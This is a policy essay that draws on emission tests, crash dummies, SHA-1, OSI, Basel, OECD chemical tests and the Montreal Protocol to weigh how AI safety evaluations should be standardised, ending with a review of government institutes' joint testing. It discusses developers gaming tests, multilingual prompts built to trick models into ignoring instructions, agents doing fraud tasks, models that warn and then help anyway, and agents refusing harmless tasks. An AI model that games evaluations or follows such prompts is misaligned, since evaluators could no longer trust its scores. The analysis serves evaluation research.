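Regulators were warned as early as November 1998, when the campaign group T&E published a study by the transport economist Per Kågeson. The study concluded that car manufacturers were doing a considerable amount of "cycle beating", and it found very high emissions of some pollutants when engines worked harder than the test required. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a replacement, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), in 2014. A year later, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test and reduced emissions only during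 it. This revelation made the old system much harder to defend.

The EU introduced the WLTP for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later, with some exceptions until 2020. Its CO<sub>2</sub> targets for 2020 still referred to the old cycle, so the European Commission had to supply software that converted new results into their old-cycle equivalents.

The new test is better, but a gap remains between official and on-road emissions. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) found that cars other than plug-in hybrids emitted 18% more on the road than their official figure in 2021 and 19% more in 2023. Plug-in hybrids emitted about five times as much as their official figure, mainly because the test assumes that owners drive on electricity much more than they do.

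This time the EU can measure the gap directly, because new cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021 and the European Commission compares their readings with the test results. The Commission changed the formula for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027. But a draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). Planned revisions can therefore still fail if the industry or its political allies object to the results.

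AI evaluation has the same features that made this fuel test go wrong, since developers can learn what a test involves and may lose a lot of money if their model fails. The problem with the fuel test was exposed because any driver could compare the official figure with petrol station receipts, but there is no similar record of how often AI models help people plan chemical attacks.

### Crash-test dummies built like the average man

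The most widely used crash-test dummy, the Hybrid III, represents a man about 175 cm tall who weighs 78 kg. General Motors developed it in the 1970s, and American regulators approved it in 1986. A single body made sense at first because engineers had to work out how forces on a dummy related to injuries in people, which took years of experiments for even one body.

By 1983, University of Michigan researchers working for the US government had already drawn up specifications for crash-test dummies representing a small woman and a large man, as well as an average man. But the main American frontal crash test continued to use only the average man. It also required cars to protect the dummy even without a seat belt, so manufacturers installed powerful airbags.

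In the 1990s those airbags killed children and small adults who were sitting close to them, often in slow crashes that they would otherwise have survived. The US government attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags in low-speed crashes. Airbags have also saved tens of thousands of lives, so the test did far more good than harm, but it did not measure the risk to people whom a strong airbag could kill.

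A rule adopted in 2000 added tests with child dummies and a small female dummy, about 150 cm tall and 49 kg, and manufacturers began phasing in compliant cars in 2003. The female dummy was largely a scaled-down version of the male one, and only about 5% of American women are smaller than the woman it represents. In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation presented a more advanced design, the THOR-05F, whose body is based on female anatomy, but it also represents a small woman rather than an average one.

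The harm that the male dummy did to women is hard to measure. In 2011, Bose and colleagues found that the odds of serious injury were 47% higher for female drivers wearing seat belts than for male drivers in comparable crashes. Later research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety attributed much of the difference to the kinds of crash women are in and to the fact that they tend to drive smaller cars. American government estimates also suggest that women's extra risk of dying in a given crash fell from about 18% in cars built before 2010 to about 6% in newer ones, even though the main dummy was modelled on the average man throughout.

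Regulators therefore reduced the problem by keeping the old test and adding others, so past results remained useful. AI evaluators could do the same. Their tests also depend on a stand-in for the public, such as students who volunteer for a laboratory trial. If a model helps students only a little but greatly helps people with some training in chemistry, adding a second group of volunteers with that training would reveal the difference, and the first group's results would still be comparable with earlier ones.

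### SHA-1 and the move to post-quantum cryptography

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of bits that works as its fingerprint. The US National Security Agency designed it, and NIST published it in 1995. When someone signs a contract digitally, the software signs the fingerprint. If a harmless contract and a fraudulent one had the same fingerprint, a criminal could get a signature on the first and attach it to the second.

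Finding two such files by brute force would take about 2<sup>80</sup> calculations. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2<sup>69</sup>, or roughly 2,000 times fewer. Almost no one could carry out even that many, but the method showed that the design was flawed. A year later NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for most signatures by the end of 2010, a deadline it later extended to the end of 2013.

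A replacement for SHA-1 had been available since 2002, when NIST published the SHA-2 family of hash functions. But a website that used SHA-2 would lose visitors whose devices did not support it, and device makers had little reason to add support quickly while websites still used SHA-1. In 2016 the payment company Worldpay needed an exception to the ban on new SHA-1 certificates because thousands of its card terminals could not use anything newer.

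Browser makers ended the standoff by announcing that their browsers would reject SHA-1 certificates, and Chrome and Firefox did so in early 2017. On 23 February that year, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. NIST plans to end all remaining uses of SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the theoretical break.

The current move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, may go faster. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024, and before December 2026, American plans gave most federal systems until 2035 to switch. On 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum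 standards, and both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. On 2 December, the National Security Agency had urged that the most sensitive American networks "immediately accelerate" their switch, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The companies could set a date within months because finished standards already existed. If NIST had waited for proof that the old methods were failing, designing and checking new ones would only be starting. But a finished replacement, though necessary, is not enough, since SHA-1 had one and still lasted for years. This time the threat looks more urgent, and much of the practical work was already under way. Browsers had begun to combine an old and a post-quantum method in the same connection, which stays secure if either method holds. By October 2025, more than half of the human web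 traffic through the internet company Cloudflare used this protection.

It is too early to call the transition quick overall. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the older methods, and two companies' plans are little evidence of how fast hospitals or card terminals will switch.

Like Wang's team, AI researchers can also expose a flaw before it does much damage. They can build a harmless model that passes a test despite having the dangerous ability. Coordination should be easier than it was for SHA-1, since a developer can adopt a better test without waiting for customers to update their devices. But cryptographers could agree on what counted as a break, whereas a developer whose model failed a new AI test could argue that the test was wrong.

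### OSI, which had official backing and lost

Official approval does not guarantee that anyone will use a standard, as the history of computer networks shows. ISO began work in 1977 on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of rules for exchanging data between computers from any manufacturer. European and North American governments supported it, partly to avoid depending on IBM. From August 1990, US federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought network equipment, and the European Community had a similar rule for public buyers.

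By then many universities and companies were using TCP/IP, which American military researchers had developed in the 1970s. It came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system, and people could see that it worked. OSI products arrived late and were often expensive. The OSI committees had tried to satisfy many governments and manufacturers, which made the specifications long and complicated. Agencies either bought OSI equipment to comply with the rule or obtained waivers, and kept using TCP/IP. In 1995 the US government dropped the requirement.

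Parts of OSI survived where they were useful, including the format of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. TCP/IP has itself become hard to replace. Engineers published a new version of its addressing system in 1995 because the old one would run out of addresses, but about half of Google's users were still connecting with the old version thirty years later.

AI standards committees have some of OSI's problems, including slow procedures and competition from faster outside bodies. Developers could ignore an ISO test that nobody required, much as they have ignored most ISO/IEC standards on AI so far. Network users were free to choose TCP/IP over OSI because it worked better for them, but car manufacturers could not choose a better driving cycle, because no car could go on sale in Europe without passing the official one. An AI test with the same legal force would also be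 protected from competition.

### How long replacement took

| Method | What was fixed | When the flaw was known | When it was replaced | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European driving cycle | One laboratory drive for every new car | 1998 | 2017 to 2020 | Evidence from the road, then the Volkswagen scandal |
| Average male dummy | One body to represent adults in the main US frontal test | By 1983 | Small female dummy added from 2003; male dummy still in use | Deaths caused by airbags |
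| SHA-1 | One way to fingerprint files | 2005 | 2017 in major browsers; by the end of 2030 in US federal standards | Browsers rejecting old certificates |
| OSI | Network rules for government purchases | About 1990 | 1995 | A free alternative that already worked |

In the three cases that involved tests or security, replacing the method took at least 12 years from the first clear warning. An AI test that lasted that long would cover many generations of models. All three would have counted as unrevised in the invented six-year comparison, where an unrevised early standard did slightly worse than waiting.

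These cases cannot show how often lock-in happens, because people remember them for having gone wrong. ISO has published more than 25,000 standards, so if only 1% had stayed in use for ten years too long, there would still be at least 250 bad examples to choose from. In a 2009 experiment, Hossain and Morgan had people choose repeatedly between competing products. An inferior product never held on, and they concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists", in a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But their participants could see what each product paid them, while people choosing between safety tests can rarely see the benefit of each.

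The sample may also leave out some of the worst cases. The driving cycle became notorious because drivers could measure their own fuel use, and SHA-1 did because mathematicians could prove it was weak. A test whose failures are rare or hard to trace could remain in use for decades without becoming a famous example.

The dates suggest that replacement depends less on how obvious a flaw is than on whether someone has both a reason to act and the power to make everyone else switch. A few browser companies could make SHA-1 useless on the public web by refusing to accept it. In AI, regulators in a large market such as the EU could refuse results from an outdated test, and so could the cloud companies that sell access to many developers' models. Either would need a better test to ask for instead, and would have to accept that some popular models might fail it.

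## When early common rules raised the minimum

Some early agreements have worked better than the European driving cycle. In the 1980s governments agreed common rules on bank capital, chemical testing and gases that damage the ozone layer before they understood these problems well, and all three agreements raised a minimum of some kind. Governments made the first big correction to the ozone rules within three years, but took 16 years to replace the banking rules and 21 to drop the most criticised chemical test.

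### What Basel I required of banks

A bank's capital is mostly money that its owners have invested or left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so more capital makes a bank safer. But capital is expensive, and a government that demands more of it puts its own banks at a disadvantage abroad. Lichtenstein's *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper* (1988) quotes a description of the result as "an inbuilt tendency towards competitive deregulation". Cihon later feared the same kind of competition in AI.

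In July 1988 the Basel Committee, made up of central banks and bank supervisors from 12 countries, agreed on a common minimum for bank capital, now known as Basel I. The committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half of that capital had to be shares and published reserves. Banks calculated their risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a percentage set for its type and adding up the results.

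| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount | Capital needed (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | $100 million | 100% | $100 million | $8 million |
| Home mortgages | $100 million | 50% | $50 million | $4 million |
| Government debt of OECD countries | $100 million | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $300 million | | $150 million | $12 million |

The Basel Committee admitted that the risk weights in its 1988 capital rule for banks involved "broad-brush judgements". Banks had to hold as much capital against a loan to the safest company in a country as against a loan to one close to bankruptcy. The rule also left out the risk from changes in interest rates, because the Committee did not yet have a satisfactory way to measure it. Countries could set higher requirements.

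### How much Basel I raised bank capital

*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reviewed more than 130 papers for the Basel Committee before it revised its bank capital rule. The average capital ratio of large banks in the main member countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. It rose most in countries that started near or below the 8% minimum. By 1999 about 100 countries had adopted the rule, though only 12 had negotiated it.

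It is hard to say how much of this rise was due to Basel I. Investors also put pressure on weak banks, and American supervisors may have become stricter during the recession of the early 1990s. Researchers therefore compared banks close to the minimum with banks well above it. In a study of 94 British banks, those close to their minimum raised their capital ratios each quarter by 0.44 percentage points more than the others. A Swiss study found a very small effect in the same direction. An American study found a difference of 2 to 8 points a year, but a new law had just required supervisors to act against banks with too little capital.

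None of these studies could observe the same banks without the rule, and Jackson and colleagues concluded that none had proved that the rule raised capital. Van Roy (2005), in *The impact of the 1988 Basel Accord on banks' capital ratios*, added that very little was known about banks outside the US. The rise of 1.9 points could overstate the rule's effect if investors would have demanded more capital anyway, or understate it if competition would otherwise have pushed ratios down. The rule most likely raised capital at the weakest banks, partly because a common ratio made it easy for investors to see which banks those were.

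### How banks moved risk around the weights

The simplest way to exploit the weights was to lend to riskier companies, which paid more interest while the capital requirement stayed the same. Securitisation was more profitable. In a securitisation, a bank sells loans to a separate company it has set up, and that company pays for them by selling bonds to investors.

Suppose a bank had $100 million of good corporate loans, which required $8 million of capital. It sold them to the separate company but promised to cover the first $4 million of losses. Good loans rarely lose more than 4% of their value, so the bank kept nearly all the risk. Under the American version of the rule, it then needed only $4 million of capital. If the separate company instead made the loans itself from the start, the bank's promise counted as an ordinary $4 million loan. The bank then needed 8% of that, or $320,000,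 which was 96% less than the original $8 million for nearly the same risk.

The common minimum worked for a few years, until the largest banks learned to get around it. By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had about $200 billion of securitised loans outstanding, not counting mortgages, which was more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks also securitise loans for other reasons, but Jackson and colleagues thought the practice was starting to make some banks' capital ratios meaningless.

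### Basel II and Basel III

In 1996, the Basel Committee added a capital requirement to cover losses on traded securities. Its *A New Capital Adequacy Framework* (2000) proposed replacing the 1988 rule with three "pillars": minimum capital, review by supervisors, and enough disclosure for investors to judge a bank. The final version, Basel II, came out in June 2004.

Basel II based many weights on credit ratings. A $100 million loan to a company with a top rating now needed $1.6 million of capital, and the same loan to a company with a very poor rating needed $12 million. This fixed the crudest fault of the old weights but made the rule depend on rating agencies, whose mistakes contributed to the financial crisis a few years later. Large banks could also use their own models to estimate risk, which gave them a new way to reduce their capital requirements.

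After the crisis, Basel III (2010) raised the minimum for the best kind of capital, common equity, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus a 2.5% buffer. It also added a leverage ratio that ignores risk weights, so a bank needs $3 million of capital for every $100 million of assets, even if they are all government bonds. In 2017 the Committee set a floor for banks that use their own models, whose risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the amount given by the standard calculation.

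The 8% minimum for total capital remains. The Committee changed what counts as capital and how banks measure their assets, but it took 16 years to replace the original weights and made the rules much stricter only in response to a financial crisis.

### One chemical test for many countries

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to test how toxic it is and give regulators the results. In 1981 the OECD countries agreed not to make companies repeat these tests in each country. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* quotes the rule, known as Mutual Acceptance of Data. Test results "shall be accepted in other Member countries" if the laboratory follows the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. Those principles cover matters such as record-keeping, and date from the 1970s, when regulators had received fraudulent data. According to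 the OECD, all 38 members and seven other countries now take part.

Governments accept each other's data but make their own decisions. For example, France and Japan can use the same study of a pesticide, and one can ban the product while the other allows it.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that its chemical safety programme saves governments and industry €309 million a year. About two-thirds of the gross saving comes from pesticides. The OECD assumed that companies launch 11 new pesticides a year, spend €21.5 million testing each one, and sell them in 3.5 regions of the world on average. Testing each pesticide once costs €236.5 million in total. Without the agreement, the OECD assumed, the other 2.5 regions would each reject 35% of the data, so companies would spend another

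2.5 × 35% × €236.5 million = €207 million.

The 35% rejection rate came from surveys of the chemical and pesticide industries, and the estimated saving depends heavily on it. At 20%, the saving on pesticides would be €118 million. The OECD thinks its assumption is cautious, because countries would probably reject more data from unfamiliar methods. It also estimates that the programme spares 32,702 animals a year from tests of new industrial chemicals.

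These figures measure money and animals, and don't show whether people are safer from chemicals. The agreement probably did raise the minimum quality of the evidence, because a careless laboratory's results lose their automatic acceptance abroad. But each government decides which tests to require, so the agreement sets no minimum level of protection.

### How long the LD50 test survived

One of the OECD's first guidelines, number 401, described the LD50 test, which estimates the dose of a chemical that kills half the animals that swallow it. The OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines* (2001) acknowledges that the test was originally designed without real consideration for avoiding unnecessary suffering. A revision in 1987 cut the number of animals per test from 30 to 20.

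The first alternative became an OECD guideline in July 1992, according to the OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001), and two more followed. The old test, Guideline 401, remained available for another ten years because some regulators thought the alternatives did not give them all the data they needed. In June 1999 officials agreed in principle to drop it once they had revised the three alternatives. They then needed extra time for legal questions and the testing of mixtures. The OECD deleted the guideline on 17 December 2002, more than 21 years after adopting it.

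When the OECD ended the old method, it withdrew automatic acceptance only from tests that began after a cutoff date. Laboratories had a year to learn the new methods, and nobody had to repeat old studies.

The replacements need only five to nine animals, according to *Acute Mammalian Oral Toxicity*, from the Canadian Council on Animal Care. But two of the three still rely on animals dying. The third relies on clear signs that a higher dose would kill, and *New supporting data to guide the use of evident toxicity* (2023) suggests that laboratories may avoid it because those signs seem subjective.

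The LD50 test was unusually controversial, and the OECD adopted 93 other new or updated guidelines between 1981 and late 2001. But *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century* reports that a new guideline often takes more than ten years to develop, so its science may be a decade old when it appears. Much of that time is spent checking that different laboratories get the same result. The OECD's *Resources for the validation of testing methods for chemicals* says that many promising methods never get through this stage, and in 2023 the OECD called for public funding for it.

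*Critical appraisal of the European Commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing* points out that companies can submit data from other validated methods without waiting for the OECD to adopt them. But those data lack the guarantee of acceptance abroad, so a company selling in several regions has a strong reason to use the older test.

### The Montreal Protocol's weak first targets

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole.

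The first targets were modest. The original text, given in UNEP's *Article 2*, required countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. It required only a freeze for halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries could wait another ten years. Even with full compliance, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising.

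But the Protocol also required scientific assessments at least every four years and gave governments a quick way to act on them. Anyone proposing a tighter limit has to circulate it six months before a meeting. Governments try to reach consensus. The original text let a two-thirds majority decide if they failed, provided those countries accounted for at least half of total consumption. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

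Governments used this procedure in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows how the limits changed for a wealthy country that used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986.

| Year | Limit in the 1987 text | Limit after London | Limit after Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80,000 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes | 25,000 tonnes |
| 1997 | 80,000 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes | 0 |
| 2000 | 50,000 tonnes | 0 | 0 |

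Another set of changes, from December 1995, took effect eight months later, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

The quick procedure works only for gases already on the list. Adding a gas requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Manufacturers had replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments meeting in Kigali in 2016 agreed to an amendment to reduce HFCs, but China did not join it until 2021 and the US until 2022. The need for ratification explains only part of the delay, because HFCs' effect on the climate also made the subject more contentious.

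### Whether the ozone layer is recovering

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. One year's ozone hole is weak evidence about that recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). American government scientists attributed its size to the weather and still think the long-term recovery is on track.

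The agreement has gaps. Companies may still make ozone-destroying gases as ingredients for other chemicals, and more of these gases escape than scientists had expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these leaks and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years. Scientists found the leaks by measuring the air, but Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the recovery.

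### Why one minimum rose faster than the others

| | Basel I | Mutual Acceptance of Data | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum that rose | Bank capital, until large banks found ways around the rule | Quality of test data | Limits on CFCs, from a 50% cut to a ban |
| What governments could measure | Capital, but not the true risk of the loans | Whether laboratories got the same results | Gases produced and gases in the air |
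| Scheduled scientific review | None | Regular updates, but no expiry date for a guideline | At least every four years |
| Agreement needed for a change | Consensus, then new rules in each country | Consensus | Two-thirds majority as a last resort |
| Alternatives | A simpler capital ratio already existed | First alternative to the LD50 test in 1992 | A few at first, many more by the early 1990s |
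| First big correction | After 16 years | After 21 years | After 3 years |

The LD50 test lasted ten years after the first better alternative appeared, so an alternative was not enough by itself to replace it. The Montreal Protocol probably benefited from rules that let countries outvote a few reluctant ones, even though governments have in practice agreed on its changes by consensus. A country that knows it could lose a vote has less reason to hold out.

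What governments measured may have mattered more. The Protocol also uses weights, because some gases destroy more ozone than others. A tonne of one common halon counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11. But every tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage, whoever makes it. Without breaking the rules, companies could meet the ozone limits only by making less of the gas. Basel I also gave all corporate loans the same weight, even though some were riskier than others, so a bank could meet the capital rule and still take more risk by choosing the riskiest loans.

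Three agreements are too few to separate these causes, and the Montreal Protocol had other advantages. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 wealthy countries paid for poorer ones to switch.

### Which conditions AI could meet

A scheduled review would be the easiest to copy. The *International AI Safety Report*, which experts from many countries first published in January 2025, already summarises the evidence, but no treaty sets up meetings where governments can tighten a common rule in response. Four years between reviews would be too long. A committee formed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have had to wait until November 2026 for its first review.

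The Paris Declaration has no quick revision procedure, but governments could also write one into an AI agreement. Suppose thirty countries agreed to bar any model that raises novices' success rate in a harmless laboratory task by more than 20 percentage points. The agreement could let a two-thirds majority lower the limit to 10 points for all thirty.

The Montreal Protocol's original text made its 50% cut automatic unless countries representing two-thirds of consumption voted to stop it. An AI agreement could likewise include a limit that tightens on a set date unless governments act to prevent it.

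Large AI powers would probably want more influence than one vote each. If a change needed the support of countries with half of the world's computing capacity for advanced AI, the US could probably block it alone. A quick procedure would also not cover dangers that nobody had listed, just as the Protocol's did not cover HFCs. New dangers may be more common in AI, so the original agreement would have to define dangers broadly.

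The OECD's system would suit governments that want to share AI test results but keep their own pass marks. It would need inspectors to check the testers, and an end date for each old method. If a laboratory trial replaced an exam on chemical weapons, results from before the exam's end date could stay valid, but new models would have to take the trial. Most of the delay would come earlier, while several institutes checked that the trial gave them all the same result, so governments should fund that work before they need the trial.

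Support for a strict common rule can depend on the alternative products available, as well as the alternative tests. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, came to support international limits when it expected to sell replacements. An AI developer with good safeguards might support a strict test because it expects to sell models that pass. Developers that let people download their models are less likely to do so, because users can often remove the safeguards and the developer may have no safe version to sell instead.

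Measurement is the hardest condition to meet. Governments can count training computation much as they count tonnes of CFCs, but computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer could also build the most capable model possible just below the threshold, as banks chose the riskiest loans within a category. Basel III's leverage ratio suggests that using two measures with different weaknesses would partly solve these problems. Regulators could require a full assessment of any model that exceeds a computation threshold or does well on a cheap test of dangerous knowledge. A developer would then have to get around both measures, but the test would be worth running only if it identified dangerous models reliably enough.

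## How mature AI evaluation methods are

The Paris Declaration's signatories have promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, so they will have to decide how much of it to settle now. A committee that turned the chemical weapons exam into an international standard would have to specify more than the questions, including how many attempts a model gets, what tools it can use, how hard the tester must try to bring out its abilities, who marks the answers, and what score counts as too dangerous.

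A test is mature enough to standardize if it measures what it claims to measure, if other testers get the same result from the same model, and if nobody can change the score without changing how dangerous the model is. Researchers call these properties validity, reproducibility and resistance to gaming. Much of governments' joint work so far has been on reproducibility.

### What the government institutes have agreed

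The international network of AI institutes met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the eight points of agreement and five open questions that the network published two months later.

The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and let that purpose determine whether they measure a model's best or typical performance. Evaluators should check their results for errors, for instance by reading transcripts, and say how uncertain the results are. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also consider a model's performance in different languages and cultures.

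These are good practices for almost any kind of measurement, but they don't specify which test a government should use or what score should cause concern. The American announcement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), called even this limited agreement a "preliminary consensus".

The members did not agree on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also left open what evaluators with little time or money should do first, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, and how flexible a reporting template should be. The last open question was how to test a whole AI system, such as a model connected to a company's files, instead of the model alone.

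The disagreement about risk models matters most for a common safety test. Without a risk model, a committee cannot tell whether a chemistry exam covers the steps where an attacker would get stuck.

By July 2026, when the network met in Seoul, individual institutes had published answers to three of the questions, according to the AI Security Institute. France's institute advised evaluators to start from the decision a result will inform, and to run light tests before resource-intensive ones. Canada's wanted evaluators to be open about their methods but withhold details such as chemical and biological test data. Singapore's wrote about testing whole systems. The AI Security Institute's account mentions no paper on risk models or reporting templates.

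### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July. It covers tests that a computer marks, often with another AI model as the judge, and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests.

| Subject | What evaluators should do | What the guidance leaves to them |
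|---|---|---|
| Questions | Use separate questions for adjusting the test and for the final score | How many questions to use |
| Prompts and settings | Record what they tried and why they chose the final version | Whether to give every model the same prompt or the one that suits it best |
| Marking | Mark all models by the same criteria, and check AI judges against people on a sample | How much disagreement to accept |
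| Attempts | Give a model several tries at each question | How many, and whether one success is enough |
| Records | Keep full logs and label each version of the test | Which records to check first when money is short |
| Uncertainty | Report a margin of error | Which statistical method to use |

The rule about separate questions prevents a common mistake. If a tester tries twenty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. On a 100-question test, that leaves only 20 to 30 questions for the final score. With 25 questions, the score of a model that gets about half right has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. The network accepts that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions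 usually matters more.

The guidance leaves out several kinds of test that are very important for safety: attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. It refers readers elsewhere for most of the problems specific to testing agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. The network also excluded building new tests and interpreting results. A country could therefore use the guidance to run the chemical weapons exam properly, but not to design the laboratory trial or decide what either result means.

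Much of the guidance builds on an unfinished NIST document, AI 800-2. NIST released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In early December, NIST's AI centre showed no final version in its list of updates. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge".

The centre's newest draft covers uplift studies, the method used in the laboratory trial, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. If a committee chose the exam over uplift studies today, it would do so before NIST had finished collecting comments on how to run such studies.

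Some of NIST's work is also moving away from universal tests. In August, NIST (2026) proposed a framework that organisations can adapt to many kinds of AI. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations rather than rely on "one-size-fits-all tests".

### Whether a test measures the danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. A model that answers 90% of chemistry questions correctly may know only what a textbook contains, and a novice using it could still fail in the laboratory. Tests can also underestimate a model, because a tester who writes poor prompts may conclude that a capable model is harmless.

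One score can also mix safety with competence. In the network's third joint test, on agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted an agent as failing if it carried out a harmful task, refused a harmless one or, in some cases, could not use its tools. The larger of the two models passed about 46% of the time and the smaller about 23%. Failures to carry out harmless tasks were common, at around 30% in English. The pass rates therefore measured incompetence as well as danger, and a more capable agent could score better without being any more cautious.

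Average scores can also hide differences in reliability. Suppose one model solves the same six of ten hacking tasks every time, and another solves each of the ten tasks on 60% of its attempts. Both score 60%, but the second is more useful to a criminal who can keep trying, and the first is more useful to a company that needs dependable results. In comments on AI 800-2, researchers at Princeton urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective because accuracy is "necessary but insufficient".

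Some tests are valid in one country but not in another. The network's second joint test included a question about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to see whether models would help with copyright violations. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping with the request was legal there.

### Whether other testers get the same result

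The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run joint tests to check reproducibility. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, published by the network, describes the first exercise, which American, British and Singaporean institutes led before the network's launch meeting in November 2024. Participants tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on school mathematics, reading and general knowledge. According to South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, the exercise showed that testing in several languages was possible but that countries needed to align their methods.

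*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, much larger exercise, in which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts asked for help with crimes, invasions of privacy and copyright violations, or were designed to trick the models into ignoring their instructions. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people marked the answers too.

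The AI judge and the human markers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). When they disagreed, the tested model had usually given a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, one model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the sample needed. The AI judge accepted this answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human marker rejected it because the detail seemed to endorse the test.

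Human marking was also an imperfect reference, because some markers changed their decision when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few people to cross-check the results.

AI judges did worse at evaluating agents. In each of nine languages, the third exercise gave agents 156 tasks that involved fraud or leaking sensitive information. One AI judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. One task required an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless. In other tasks, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted that as a failure, but some AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished the task.

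The AI judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than people. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose people pass an agent on 72 of 156 tasks, or 46%. An AI judge disagrees on 39 tasks, passing 30 that people failed and failing 9 that people passed, which raises the agent's score to 93 tasks, or 60%. If two countries both required 55%, the agent would be legal only in the one that used the AI judge.

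Other studies suggest that how closely AI judges agree with human markers depends heavily on what they have to decide. Researchers often measure agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual test of AI agents, an AI judge scored 0.97 against human markers in English on the cases that needed an AI judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which agreement averaged 0.31 when AI models rated single answers and 0.49 when they chose the better of two. Agreement was especially low for Bengali and Odia. A standard could allow AI judges for tasks with a clear right answer and require human markers for the rest.

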